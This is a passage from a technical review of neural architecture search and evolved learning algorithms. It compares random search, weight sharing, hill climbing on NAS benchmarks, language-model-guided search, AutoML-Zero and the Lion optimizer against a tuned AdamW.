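| DARTS, as published | 2.76% | 55.7 |
| Random search with early stopping | 3.03% (best of ten training runs: 2.85%) | 56.4 |
| Random search with weight sharing | 2.85% | 55.5 |

Random search with early stopping reached 2.85% error on CIFAR-10, against 2.89% for ENAS, and a perplexity of 56.4 on Penn Treebank, against 56.3. The 2.85% is the best of ten training runs of one architecture, and the ten runs averaged 3.03%, so it does not show that random search was better on CIFAR-10. The published ENAS perplexity may be too favourable, because Li and Talwalkar could not reproduce it and the ENAS architecture reached only 58.6 with the DARTS training code. DARTS did better than random search with early stopping on both tasks.

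A human-designed network, which combined a conventional recurrent network with a new type of output layer, reached a perplexity of 54.4 on Penn Treebank, better than every automated method. The searches could change only the recurrent cell, not the output layer, so no search strategy would have found this improvement. Li and Talwalkar expected the new layer to improve their own network as well.

Li and Talwalkar also checked 12 papers that had introduced new search methods at leading conferences since 2018, and found that none of the results were exactly reproducible. Six of the papers came with code for both the search and the final evaluation, but none with the random seeds, which determine the chance events in a run. The results could still be correct. When they ran DARTS themselves, its average error was 2.78%, close to the published 2.76%.

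### Weight sharing

Weight sharing reduces the compute per trial far more than early stopping does. The researcher trains one large network, a supernet, that contains every candidate as a subnetwork. In Li and Talwalkar's version, each training step picks a random architecture, activates only its connections and operations, and updates only their weights. The researcher can then measure any candidate's accuracy using the supernet's weights, without training the candidate separately. Li and Talwalkar scored thousands of random architectures this way and trained only the most promising from scratch. They estimate that each architecture takes four GPU-hours on CIFAR-10 with full training, 19 minutes with early stopping and 0.8 minutes with weight sharing.

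This combination averaged 2.85% error on CIFAR-10, close to DARTS, and its perplexity of 55.5 on Penn Treebank beat every earlier automated method in the comparison. But the results varied between runs. Six searches on CIFAR-10 averaged 2.92%, and a second search on Penn Treebank ended at 56.5. The one-point difference between the two Penn Treebank searches is larger than the gap between DARTS and random search with early stopping.

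Shared weights also give unreliable scores, because a candidate's accuracy with borrowed weights may differ from its accuracy when trained on its own. In *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search*, Yu, Sciuto and colleagues (2019) trained each network in a reduced space of 32 recurrent networks ten times to obtain its true rank, then compared this with its rank under weight sharing. The rank correlation was −0.004, which means that weight sharing ordered about half of the pairs correctly, as chance would. In a space of convolutional networks, the correlation was 0.195, or about 60% of pairs in the right order.

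A controller trained on such scores learns mostly from noise, so its failure to beat random search is weak evidence of how well it would do with accurate scores. When Yu and colleagues trained the search methods without weight sharing in the convolutional space, the methods beat random sampling by a significant margin.

The value of weight sharing seems to depend on the search space and on how the researcher trains the supernet. In one search space, *To Share or Not To Share* (2020) estimates that random search guided by shared weights has only a 61% chance of beating ordinary random search given the same time. *An Analysis of Super-Net Heuristics in Weight-Sharing NAS* (Yu, Ranftl and Salzmann, 2021) tested 14 common training tricks and found that several made the architecture rankings worse. With a properly trained supernet, random search was competitive with much more complex algorithms.

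### The average architecture

Two studies compared architectures found by search with the average architecture in the same search space, the random-sampling baseline that Lindauer and Hutter recommend. A search method that cannot beat this average is no better than picking an architecture at random.

In their 2019 study, Yu and colleagues ran ENAS, DARTS and a third method, NAO, ten times each and compared the results with ten random architectures. On Penn Treebank, no method was significantly better than the random architectures, and NAO was worse. On CIFAR-10, all three beat the random architectures by 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points. The lead was statistically significant for ENAS and NAO but not for DARTS.

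Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, extended the test to eight methods and five image datasets. For each combination, they compared eight searched architectures with eight random ones from the same space, trained in the same way. In 13 of the 40 comparisons, the searched architectures were worse on average. Only PDARTS beat the average random architecture on all five datasets. Most developers had tuned their methods on CIFAR-10, which may be why results were less consistent on the other datasets.

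Yang and colleagues trained 214 random architectures from the DARTS space, which contains about 10¹⁸. The architectures' mean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 97.03%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points and a range of 96.18% to 97.56%. Retraining an architecture with a different seed changed its accuracy by 0.13 points on average, so part of this narrow spread came from chance variation between training runs.

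Such a narrow spread limits what any search strategy can gain. The 2020 challenge's winner had a 121-fold sample efficiency, which corresponds to a gain of about 1.4 standard deviations if scores are normally distributed. Here, that would add only about 0.3 percentage points.

The training recipe had a much larger effect, and the comparison that Lindauer and Hutter cite comes from this study. Yang and colleagues trained eight random architectures with the most elaborate recipe they tested. The best reached 98.15% accuracy, only 0.25 points below the best published result, with almost no search. Similarly, Zoph and colleagues lowered the error of a small NASNet-A from 3.41% to 2.65% by adding cutout, which hides part of each training image.

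Even the choice of operations mattered little. Yang and colleagues replaced the usual set with a deliberately inferior one, sampled 56 new architectures and found accuracy only 0.18 points lower. They attribute the search space's strong performance to the hand-designed structure of the cells and the stack.

### Larger search spaces

These negative results came mostly from small datasets and heavily constrained spaces. Even in a small space, random search can fall short of the optimum. *Neural Predictor for Neural Architecture Search* (2019) reports that, in a benchmark of 423,624 architectures, the best of 2,000 random architectures averaged 93.66% accuracy, compared with 94.18% for the best in the space.

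In *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?*, Bender, Liu and colleagues (2020) tested whether random search would fall further behind in larger search spaces. Their method, TuNAS, combines reinforcement learning with weight sharing. They used ImageNet and required every network to run at a set speed, as a phone application might. To make the baseline fair, they checked the speed of random networks before training and discarded those that missed the target.

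| Search space | Possible networks | Average random network | Best of 20 random | Best of 250 random | TuNAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProxylessNAS | 10²¹ | 74.1% | 75.4% | 75.6% | 76.3% |
| ProxylessNAS, enlarged | 10²⁸ | 72.1% | 74.4% | 74.8% | 76.4% |
| Similar to MobileNetV3 | 10⁴³ | 71.7% | 74.1% | 74.9% | 76.6% |

One TuNAS search takes about as much computation as training 15 to 30 random networks. With roughly equal computation, TuNAS's lead over random search grew from 0.9 points in the smallest search space to 2.5 in the largest. Random search with 250 networks used about ten times as much computation as TuNAS and still scored lower in all three spaces, so a factor of about ten is only a lower limit on TuNAS's advantage in efficiency.

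The first two rows also show that TuNAS's lead grew in the enlarged space mainly because bad candidates became more common. In the smallest space, the number of filters in each layer followed hand-tuned values similar to those from an earlier search that used more compute. The enlarged space left these numbers open, which lowered the average random network's accuracy by two points but raised TuNAS's result by only 0.1. An existing network that both spaces contain scored 76.2%, almost as high as TuNAS's result in either.

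The dispute has not entirely ended. The 2026 survey *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* still describes random search as often matching or surpassing structured methods on a fixed budget. It relies on Bergstra and Bengio's argument that random search beats grid search because only a few hyperparameters matter. That argument is weaker for spaces like the enlarged search space, where a network needs suitable filter numbers in many layers at once.

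### Language models that propose architectures

A language model trained on the research literature can suggest architectures or write the search space. *PhaseNAS* (2025) uses a small language model to generate varied candidates, then switches to a larger one to refine them once a candidate passes a threshold. All components come from predefined groups, so a fair test of the models' contribution would compare their choices with random ones from the same groups.

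*Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (Jeong, Kim and Kim, 2026) included both random and evolutionary baselines. In their system, AgentNAS, a language model (usually Claude Sonnet 4.6) proposes architectures and training recipes, sees the results and tries again, for up to 160 trials. It then divides its best network into replaceable parts and writes several alternatives for each. Aging evolution searches the combinations for up to another 160 trials.

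To measure how much the language model's own design helped, Jeong and colleagues also started evolution from a standard published network, with alternatives that the model had written. With 160 trials each, the model's designs were better on four of the five tasks on which both versions ran. The exception was NinaPro, where the model's design had 8.4% error and evolution from the standard network had 6.7%. On CIFARTile, a classification task made from tiled CIFAR-10 images, the model's design had 11.2% error and evolution from the standard network had 22.0%. Evolution in einspace, an older, hand-written search space, still had 39.4% error on CIFARTile after 500 trials.

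The language model could choose the whole training recipe, while evolution could adjust only the learning rate. To separate the effect of the recipe from that of the architecture, Jeong and colleagues kept the model's first architecture and let the model tune only the recipe for 160 trials. On CIFARTile this lowered the error from 69.6% to 57.2%, compared with 11.2% when the model could also change the architecture. Changing both was better than tuning the recipe alone on five of six tasks. Better training cannot make up for a starting architecture that suits the task badly. By contrast, Yang and colleagues found that the recipe mattered more on CIFAR-10, where all the candidates were already good.

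Evolution and random search did about equally well within the spaces that the language model built, each winning on three of six tasks. The choice of space mattered much more. On CIFARTile, random search reached 11.3% error after 160 trials in the model's space, but 69.1% after 1,000 trials in the einspace search space. Most of that advantage came from the network at the centre of the model's space, which already had 11.2% error and had taken up to 160 trials to find.

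The language model improved its designs quickly and then stopped making progress. In several of the cases tested, switching to evolution at that point gave better results than getting more proposals from the model. Over ten repeats, the evolutionary search improved the model's design significantly on three of six tasks, for example reducing error on CIFARTile from 10.3% to 9.1%. On the other three, average test error rose slightly.

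Evolution was also limited to the alternatives that the model had written. On Darcy Flow, a fluid-flow prediction task, three Claude models proposed the same general type of network, but evolution improved only the one from Claude Opus 4.6. Opus had included a lighter version of the main layer among its alternatives, and evolution selected it. Sonnet's alternatives all kept the layer's original way of mixing information, so evolution had no useful change to make there.

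## Hill climbing on architecture benchmarks

Google's fifteen searches took about 130 GPU-years, so few groups could repeat them often enough to separate small differences from luck. Architecture benchmarks record the accuracy of every architecture in a search space in advance. A search then looks up each score instead of training a network, so one ordinary computer can simulate hundreds of searches. On these benchmarks, plain hill climbing did about as well as much more complicated methods, and often better when the scores contained little noise.

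### Stored and predicted accuracies

*NAS-Bench-101* (Ying, Klein and colleagues, 2019) is a table of CIFAR-10 results for all 423,624 architectures in a small space of convolutional cells. A cell has at most nine connections and five operations, which are of three types. Ying and colleagues trained each architecture three times at each of four training lengths, which took over 100 years of computing time on TPUs, Google's machine learning chips. A lookup returns one of the three results at random, so a simulated search has the same evaluation noise as a real one. They simulated 500 searches with each of several methods, which would have taken more than 900 TPU-years with real training.

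*NAS-Bench-201* (Dong and Yang, 2020) covers a smaller space on three image datasets. Each cell has six connections with five options each, which gives 5⁶ = 15,625 architectures.

Nobody can train all 10¹⁸ architectures in the DARTS space. To build the benchmark NAS-Bench-301, Zela, Siems and colleagues (2020) trained about 60,000 of them and fitted models that predict the accuracy of the rest (*Surrogate NAS Benchmarks*).

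A model's prediction of an architecture's score can be more accurate than the score measured in a single training run. Zela and colleagues trained a model on one result per architecture in NAS-Bench-101, then compared its predictions with the average of the other two results. The predictions were off by 0.34 percentage points on average, compared with 0.45 for the single measured results. The model does better because it combines evidence from similar architectures, which averages out some of the noise.

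### Hill climbing against four other methods

White, Nolen and Savani (2020), in *Exploring the Loss Landscape in Neural Architecture Search*, tested hill climbing on all three benchmarks. Its basic version works as follows:

1. Pick an architecture at random and evaluate it.
2. Evaluate all its neighbours, which are the architectures that differ from it by one operation or connection.
3. If the best neighbour beats the current architecture, move there and return to step 2.
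4. Otherwise stop, and start again from a new random architecture if any budget remains.

White and colleagues gave each method 300 evaluations per run and averaged the results over 200 runs. An architecture in NAS-Bench-101 can have about 30 neighbours, and one in the DARTS space has more than a hundred, so evaluating every neighbour would use up the budget in a few steps. On these two benchmarks, they therefore used a variant of hill climbing that tries neighbours in random order and moves as soon as it finds a better one.

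White and colleagues compared hill climbing with random search, aging evolution, standard Bayesian optimization and BANANAS, which is Bayesian optimization with neural networks as the surrogate model. They ran the comparison under normal noise and again with less noise, which they achieved by averaging the three recorded results for each architecture or, on NAS-Bench-301, the predictions of several models.

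Under normal noise, hill climbing performed about as well as Bayesian optimization on NAS-Bench-101 and NAS-Bench-301. With reduced noise, it outperformed all four competing methods on both benchmarks. White and colleagues reduced the population size for evolution to suit the short budget but otherwise kept the competing methods' existing settings, so more tuning might have narrowed the gap.

### Noise and local optima

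Hill climbing stops at a local optimum, an architecture that scores better than all its neighbours, even if a much better one exists elsewhere. NAS-Bench-201 has only 15,625 architectures, so researchers can count every local optimum. White and colleagues started a climb from each architecture. They did this using the CIFAR-10 scores with reduced noise, the scores with normal noise, and random numbers in place of the scores.

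| Scores | Local optima | Climbs that reach the best architecture | Average rounds per climb | Estimated trials to find the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced noise | 21 | 47.4% | 5.36 | 240 |
| Normal noise | 55 | 6.71% | 4.97 | 1,560 |
| Random numbers | 616 | 0.717% | 2.56 | 7,800 |

The figure of 616 is close to the number expected by chance. Each architecture has 24 neighbours, since each of its six connections has four alternatives. If scores are random, each architecture has a 1 in 25 chance of beating all its neighbours, which gives an expected 625 local optima. The real scores produce far fewer because similar architectures have similar accuracies, so most architectures other than the best have a more accurate neighbour.

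The last column is a rough calculation from the other figures. The first round of a climb evaluates 25 architectures and each later round about 20 new ones, because the search has already tested the other neighbours. With reduced noise, a climb therefore takes about 112 trials, and the search needs 2.1 climbs on average to reach the best architecture. Random search would need about 7,800 trials to find the best of the 15,625 architectures. By this measure, hill climbing has a sample-efficiency factor of about 33 with reduced noise and five with normal noise. With random numbers it has no advantage, as the no-free-lunch theorem predicts.

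Measuring each candidate more accurately reduces the total training here. Averaging three results triples the training per candidate, so 240 trials take about 720 training runs, less than half the 1,560 that hill climbing takes with single measurements.

Noise creates local optima by hiding small improvements. Suppose a neighbour is truly 0.1 percentage points better than the current architecture, and single measurements have a standard deviation of 0.2 points. The neighbour will appear worse 36% of the time, or 27% of the time if the search averages three measurements of each architecture. The risk is higher in a real search because the current architecture's score probably includes some luck.

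Ying and colleagues found a similarly smooth landscape in NAS-Bench-101, where accuracies were correlated between architectures up to about six changes apart. A random draw has about a 1 in 50,000 chance of hitting one of the twelve best architectures, but 35% of the space lies within six changes of one of them. A local search can therefore get useful information from accuracy long before it gets close to the best design.

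One result from White and colleagues does not fit this account. Every method did worse on the NAS-Bench-201 scores for ImageNet16-120, a reduced version of ImageNet, after the researchers averaged the measurements. They attribute this to the very high noise in the original scores, but high noise alone does not explain why averaging would make the search harder.

Inaccurate measurement can also reduce the benefit of early stopping. Hyperband and BOHB sped up search less than usual on NAS-Bench-101. Ying and colleagues attribute this to the weak correlation between architectures' ranks after short training and after full training.

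### What a learned predictor adds

Even with a large budget, random search falls clearly short of 94.18% test accuracy on NAS-Bench-101. That figure is the average result of training every architecture once and picking the one with the best validation score. One architecture has a higher test accuracy, 94.32%, but validation scores are too noisy to identify it reliably.

*Neural Predictor for Neural Architecture Search* compares random search and evolution with a surrogate-model method on this benchmark. The method trains 172 random architectures, about 0.04% of the space, and fits a network that predicts accuracy from a cell's operations and connections. Some cells train very badly, so a first network screens out those likely to score below 91%, and a second ranks the rest. The method then trains the architectures with the highest predictions and keeps the one that scores best in validation.

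| Method | Networks trained | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 2,000 | 93.66% |
| Evolution | 2,000 | 93.97% |
| Evolution | 5,000 | 94.04% |
| Neural predictor | about 220 | 94.04% |
| Every architecture, best validation score | 423,624 | 94.18% |

Evolution needed 23 times as many trials as the predictor to reach 94.04%. About 172 of the predictor's 220 trials were random draws, so nearly all the gain came from choosing the last 50 or so well. The predictor can do this because it learns from every trial, including the bad ones, and can then rank thousands of untried architectures with very little compute. Evolution uses a bad result only to avoid copying that architecture.

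The predictor's advantage over hill climbing may be smaller than a factor of 23, since White and colleagues found that hill climbing outperformed evolution on this benchmark when noise was low. Its advantage over random search is probably larger, since Ying and colleagues found that evolution, SMAC and BOHB all reached random search's final score about five times as fast as random search did. But the two factors refer to different target accuracies, so multiplying them would not give a reliable estimate of the predictor's advantage over random search.

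The predictor's results also depend on how many of the available trials are used to train it. With only 43 or 86 training examples, its predictions were too poor, and with 860, too few trials were left to test the architectures it ranked highest.

In the ProxylessNAS search space on ImageNet, the predictor beat random search when each trained 256 networks. It also found networks about as good as those from ProxylessNAS, a weight-sharing method, but training its 256 networks took 47.5 times as much compute as one ProxylessNAS search.

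### Larger spaces and a second goal

An early test by White and colleagues suggested that hill climbing does poorly in the full DARTS space. Zela and colleagues reproduced this result on their benchmark in a few seconds. After about 12 simulated GPU-days, hill climbing was the worst method they compared, behind even random search. When they let it run about ten times as long, it became one of the best, and they confirmed this with real training. It probably started slowly because evaluating all the neighbours of a poor starting point takes so many trials. That would also explain why the variant that moves as soon as it finds an improvement did well within 300 evaluations.

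In the DARTS space, random search stopped improving and had found none of the best architectures after tens of thousands of evaluations. BANANAS found better architectures than random search did, and found them orders of magnitude faster. In another space, with about 10²¹ architectures, evolution was at least eight times as fast as random search and a Bayesian method at least 16 times. Both also reached final error rates one to two percentage points lower than random search, a much larger gap than on NAS-Bench-101.

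The advantage of local search also grows when good candidates are rare for another reason. In *Local Search is a Remarkably Strong Baseline for Neural Architecture Search*, Den Ottelander, Dushatskiy and colleagues (2020) searched for networks that were both accurate and quick to run. On NAS-Bench-101, they found negligible differences between random search, local search and two evolutionary algorithms. They then built a benchmark of 208,537 networks, each a sequence of 14 blocks with three options per block. One option leaves the data unchanged and so makes the network smaller.

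Local search clearly beat random search on this benchmark and nearly matched the evolutionary algorithms. Random draws rarely produce very small networks, since the chance of drawing the "unchanged" option in all 14 positions is about one in five million. Local search can reach small networks by removing one block at a time.

### How far the benchmarks resemble research

Critics argue that these spaces are too easy and too uniform to show which search methods are best. Lopes, Degardin and Alexandre (2023), in *Are Neural Architecture Search Benchmarks Well Designed?*, found that scores in NAS-Bench-101 and NAS-Bench-201 cluster near the top. Convolutions make up 84% of the operations in the ten best cells of NAS-Bench-101 and 77% in the best cells of NAS-Bench-201. A search that tried only convolutions would therefore do well without learning much about how to combine operations.

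This dominance probably also helps hill climbing. In NAS-Bench-101, replacing a 3×3 convolution with a 1×1 convolution lowers accuracy by 1.2 percentage points on average, and replacing it with pooling lowers accuracy by 2.0. If a change usually has the same effect regardless of the rest of the cell, a search can improve the parts one at a time and rarely gets stuck. It would get stuck more often if an improvement required several changes that each lowered accuracy on their own.

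The DARTS space is nominally far larger, but *On Redundancy and Diversity in Cell-based Neural Architecture Search* (Wan, Ru and colleagues, 2022) found that much of its variety has little effect on accuracy. In the best 5% of more than 50,000 architectures, only three of the seven available operations mattered much. On average, a network could lose its five least important operations, out of 16, before accuracy fell significantly. Replacing the reduction cell with a copy of the normal cell also made no significant difference.

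Wan and colleagues turned the patterns they found in good cells into a few simple rules. Random architectures that followed these rules matched or beat those found by the best published search methods. This is a small example of directed design, because the researchers worked out what made architectures good and changed the search space accordingly. But the patterns resembled familiar ones from human-designed networks, and Wan and colleagues doubt that anyone can discover truly novel architectures in such spaces.

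There is some evidence that rankings of search methods hold in larger spaces of the same kind. Ying and colleagues compared random search with two kinds of evolution on the 64,500 smallest cells in NAS-Bench-101 and then on the whole benchmark, and the methods ranked in the same order both times. Zela and colleagues are more cautious about small benchmarks. They argue that finding something as new as the Transformer, the architecture behind most language models, would require much more expressive search spaces.

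The 2023 survey *Neural Architecture Search* recommends testing methods on many different benchmarks and describes NAS-Bench-360, a suite whose ten tasks include protein folding and controlling prosthetics. *Omnipresent Yet Overlooked* (2025) still includes the older NAS-Bench-101 and NAS-Bench-201 among its test problems.

More varied tasks would address only part of the problem. On all three benchmarks, people have already decided what counts as a small change, made sure that most changes produce a network that trains, and chosen the score to improve. A researcher with a new idea often has to do all of this before hill climbing can begin.

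## Evolving learning algorithms from basic arithmetic

In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) extended the search to the layers and the training method, which architecture benchmarks fix in advance. Their candidates are whole learning algorithms, written as short programs from a set of 65 elementary operations, such as adding two numbers, taking a sine or multiplying a matrix by a vector. They picked operations that students typically learn by the end of high school and excluded derivatives, so a program that learns by following a gradient has to compute the gradient from the other operations. Good programs are extremely rare in this space, and blind local search outperforms random search by far more here than in architecture search.

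### How the search builds and scores a program

Each candidate program has three functions, which share a small memory for numbers, vectors and matrices:

- Setup runs once and can, for example, set the initial weights and the learning rate.
- Predict reads the features of one example and writes a prediction to a fixed place in memory.
- Learn then reads the correct answer and can change anything in memory, including the weights.

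To score a candidate, the search runs Setup once and then alternates Predict and Learn over the training examples. It then runs Predict alone on separate validation examples to measure accuracy. It repeats the process on several small tasks and uses the median result as the score.

The search method is aging evolution, as in Google's architecture searches, but the population starts with empty programs. Each mutation inserts or removes a single instruction, replaces every instruction in one function with random ones, or changes one argument of an instruction, such as a constant or the memory address it reads. Removals are twice as likely as insertions, which stops programs from growing unnecessarily.

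The programs and tasks are so small that one processor core can test 2,000 to 10,000 candidates per second. Part of this speed comes from detecting duplicates. The search runs each new program briefly and, if its first 20 predictions match those of an earlier program, reuses the earlier score, which made the search four times as fast.

### Rare solutions and the advantage of evolution

Real and colleagues measured the density of good solutions by running random search for a long time and counting the programs that had a lower error than a hand-designed algorithm. They did this for linear tasks, where the answer is a weighted sum of eight features, and for affine tasks, which also add a constant. In one version of each task the search had to find only the learning function, and in the other the full algorithm.

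Random search would have found nothing in the full space, so for this comparison Real and colleagues allowed only the operations that a known solution needs and fixed the length of each function to match that solution. The table gives the densities and success ratios from *AutoML-Zero* (2020), along with the number of trials they imply for evolution.

| Task | Random programs per success | Evolved programs per success | Advantage of evolution |
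|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, learning function only | 10⁶ | about 340,000 | 2.9 |
| Linear, full algorithm | 10⁷ | about 1.8 million | 5.6 |
| Affine, learning function only | 10⁹ | about 6.7 million | 150 |
| Affine, full algorithm | 10¹² | about 43 million | 23,000 |

Good programs were a million times rarer for the hardest task than for the easiest, but evolution needed only about 130 times as many trials. At 10,000 programs per second, one core would take about three years to test 10¹² random programs and a little over an hour to test 43 million.

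The last column compares successes per program tested, so it amounts to a sample-efficiency factor. It probably understates evolution's advantage, because Real and colleagues counted at most one success per run to avoid counting copies of the same program. Each run tested only about 10,000 programs, and roughly one run in 4,300 succeeded on the hardest task. Evolution therefore depended on many restarts, even though it was much more efficient than random search.

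In *AutoML-Zero*, a blog post about the work, Real and Liang (2020) describe evolution as tens of thousands of times faster than random search, a figure that applies only to the hardest of the four tasks. On linear regression, where about one program in ten million was good enough, evolution was less than six times as fast as random search.

### Stepping stones

Evolution outperforms random search because it can build on partial solutions. Suppose a program needs six correct instructions, and a random instruction has a 1% chance of being right. A random program works about once in 10¹² draws. If each correct instruction raises the score on its own, a search that replaces one instruction at a time and keeps improvements needs only about 1,500 trials. Random search gains nothing from a program with five correct instructions, because it draws the next program from scratch.

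In real programs, an instruction may not help on its own. For example, one that computes an error is useless until another instruction uses the result. If the six instructions help only in two groups of three, and each trial replaces a whole group, the search needs about three million trials. Evolution needed about 43 million on the affine task, where good programs were just as rare. This suggests that evolution found some useful intermediate steps but often had to get several instructions right at once.

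One of the larger experiments started from empty programs and improved them in steps. The first useful programs were linear models with fixed weights. The next ones adjusted their weights with a faulty version of gradient descent, which later mutations corrected. Evolution then improved the model and the learning rule. Each of these programs scored better than its predecessors, so evolution could keep it and change it further.

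The search also keeps programs whose mutations have no immediate effect on the score, because two programs that behave identically now may behave differently after another mutation.

### Rediscovering backpropagation

Random search failed completely once the task involved a nonlinear function. Real and colleagues generated the correct answers for this task with a small "teacher" network with one hidden layer and ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. With only one teacher to imitate, evolution wrote that teacher's weights directly into the program. With many teachers, such as 100, a program had to learn different weights for each, and evolution produced a program that trained a two-layer network by backpropagation.

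The evolved Learn function computes the error, passes it back through the second layer and blocks it wherever ReLU had output zero. It then uses the result to update the first layer's weights correctly. Its update for the second layer is approximate, but good enough for the network to learn.

Real and colleagues made this discovery much easier by again fixing the length of each function and allowing only operations that a two-layer network needs. The Learn function could use only eight operations, including the step function, which is the derivative of ReLU. Evolution still had to find the right combination and order of operations, which random search failed to do even with the same help.

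### Comparison with a hand-designed network

Real and colleagues removed most of these aids for their main experiments. Predict and Learn could each use 58 operations and vary in length. Each task was to distinguish two of CIFAR-10's ten image classes, with each image compressed to between 8 and 256 numbers. To add variety, half of the processes searched on similar tasks with handwritten digits. An experiment used 10,000 processor cores for five days, or about 137 core-years. The run the paper describes in detail tested about 10¹² programs.

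In 13 of 20 experiments, the resulting algorithm beat a two-layer network on pairs of classes that the search had not used. Real and colleagues then tuned the best algorithm's constants and tested it on full-size images. They used as much computation to tune the hand-designed baselines as they had used to find and tune the evolved algorithm.

| Source of the two-class tasks | Best evolved algorithm | Two-layer network | Logistic regression |
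|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.06% | 82.22% | 77.65% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 88.12% | 85.14% | 59.58% |
| Downsampled ImageNet | 80.78% | 78.44% | 76.44% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 98.60% | 98.21% | 97.90% |

The evolved algorithm adds noise to its inputs, multiplies features together and rescales each gradient to the same length. It predicts with the sum of its weights from all training steps, which for classification is equivalent to averaging them. Removing this last feature and retuning the rest lowered validation accuracy by 4.11 points, more than twice the algorithm's lead over the two-layer network on CIFAR-10. Researchers already knew about weight averaging, and Real and colleagues found that it helped simpler algorithms too. A human baseline that included it might have closed much of the gap.

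Some evolved programs also needed human repair. One program set its learning rate to the length of a particular vector, which happened to be a good value on the small tasks. On larger inputs the length changed, and accuracy could fall dramatically. Real and colleagues had to find such lines by reading the code and replace them with tunable constants.

Evolution could nevertheless adapt an algorithm to a specific problem without a model of what was wrong. When Real and colleagues started from the evolved two-layer network and allowed only 10 passes through the training data, all 30 runs produced a learning rate that falls during training. With 100 passes, only three of 30 did. With very few training examples, eight of 30 runs added noise inside the network, a known way to reduce overfitting, but none did with ten times as many examples.

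These algorithms were still far behind the best human designs of the time. The search space could not express convolution or batch normalization, a common way to stabilize training using statistics from a group of examples. Programs processed one example at a time, and without loops, each layer of a deep network would have had to evolve separately. The evolved algorithm scored 84% at telling two CIFAR-10 classes apart, where guessing gives 50%, while random networks from the hand-built DARTS space averaged 97% on all ten classes. Real and Liang acknowledged that they had yet to evolve a fundamentally new algorithm.

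### Starting from human designs

Later searches avoided much of this rediscovery by starting from designs that people had already refined. *Primer* (2021) used evolution to modify the Transformer. On the task used for the search, the resulting model reached the same quality as the original with less than half the computation. The two changes that helped most reliably in other codebases were squaring the output of ReLU and adding a small convolution to attention, which lets each position combine information from nearby positions.

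Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, searched for a better optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. They started from AdamW, the standard choice for language models. AdamW keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first average by the square root of the second. It also shrinks all weights slightly at each step (weight decay).

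The programs in this search could use 45 mathematical functions, and good ones were again rare. The best of more than two million random programs was significantly worse than AdamW on a small test task. Evolution that started from AdamW clearly beat random search with four times as much computation. Some of that advantage could come from the starting point rather than the method, since random search did not begin from AdamW. A fairer baseline started from AdamW and changed only its constants. Evolution beat that too, again with a quarter of the computation, so changing the program's structure helped.

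The full search took about 3,000 TPU-days. Each run generated between 200,000 and 300,000 programs, but only 20,000 to 30,000 needed training because the rest duplicated earlier ones. Many programs did well on the small search tasks but poorly on larger ones, so Chen and colleagues tested promising candidates on tasks ten and then a hundred times as large.

The selected program contained an arcsine and a hyperbolic cosine that had no useful effect. Chen and colleagues removed these and other unnecessary steps, and combined what remained into a simple optimizer named Lion. With *g* for the current gradient, *m* for its running average, *w* for the weights, η for the learning rate and λ for the strength of weight decay, one step is:

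*u* = sign(0.9*m* + 0.1*g*)

*w* ← *w* − η(*u* + λ*w*)

*m* ← 0.99*m* + 0.01*g*

Apart from weight decay, Lion moves every weight by the same amount, and only the direction depends on the gradient. It stores one running average per weight instead of AdamW's two, which saves memory. People had already designed optimizers that use only the sign of the gradient, but Lion updates its running average differently.

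*Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) describes a later search that also found an optimizer with sign-based updates, though this one kept some of the terms that AdamW uses to scale its updates. The search scored candidates on training runs of only 500 steps, so the optimizer it found may not suit longer training.

### Lion against a well-tuned AdamW

Chen and colleagues reported that Lion raised the accuracy of some image classifiers by up to two percentage points and matched AdamW with as little as one-fifth of the computation in one set of image experiments. On a collection of books, it trained a 731-million-parameter language model twice as fast as AdamW. They also reported that the difference between the two was not statistically significant on some large language and image-text datasets.

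Comparisons like these depend heavily on how well researchers tune the older method. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) found in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* that many papers ran AdamW at a poor learning rate when comparing it with new optimizers. Changing that one setting made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters. Papers had claimed speedups of about that size for several new optimizers.

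Wen and colleagues tuned AdamW and ten other optimizers separately, changing one hyperparameter at a time until no change gave a meaningful improvement. They trained language models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters and measured speed by how much training data each optimizer needed to reach a given loss. Lion was at most 5% slower than AdamW and sometimes slightly faster. Chen and colleagues had found that Lion's speedup tended to grow with model size, but in this test Lion did worse relative to AdamW as models got larger.

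Separate tuning matters especially for Lion because its best weight decay in these experiments was about 0.6, compared with about 0.1 for AdamW. A test that gives both optimizers the same value puts one of them at a disadvantage.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *OmniOpt*, obtained a worse result for Lion. On a language model with one billion parameters, Lion reached a perplexity of 17.02, compared with 14.48 for AdamW. They had turned weight decay off, which may have hurt Lion more because it normally needs a larger amount. In a second set of experiments with weight decay on, they trained models on much longer texts. Lion was still worse in all eight settings, though often only slightly. In the closest case, its perplexity was 20.38 against 20.33.

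Lion did keep its practical advantages. On the billion-parameter model, its update took 12.5 milliseconds, compared with 18.6 for AdamW, and it needed half as much memory for its running averages. The update is only part of each training step, so total training time would differ by a smaller percentage.

### Other new optimizers

In the tests by Wen and colleagues, people had designed the fastest optimizers around the matrix structure of a network's weights. AdamW and Lion treat every weight separately, while these optimizers, including SOAP and Muon, transform whole matrices of gradients. Their speedup over a tuned AdamW never exceeded 1.4 times and fell to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. Their designers used mathematical ideas about how weight matrices behave, so their lead over Lion is some evidence for directed design. The comparison was not controlled, because nobody gave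 the human designers and the evolutionary search that found Lion the same budget.

Later results make it less certain that the advantage disappears in larger models. Wen and colleagues predicted from their smaller runs that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at seven billion parameters. But *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) found that both matrix-based optimizers consistently beat AdamW on models with several billion parameters trained on trillions of words or word fragments. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) again measured a speedup of about 10% for Muon at 1.2 billion parameters. A modified version achieved a speedup of 20% to 30%, and its lead grew with longer training.

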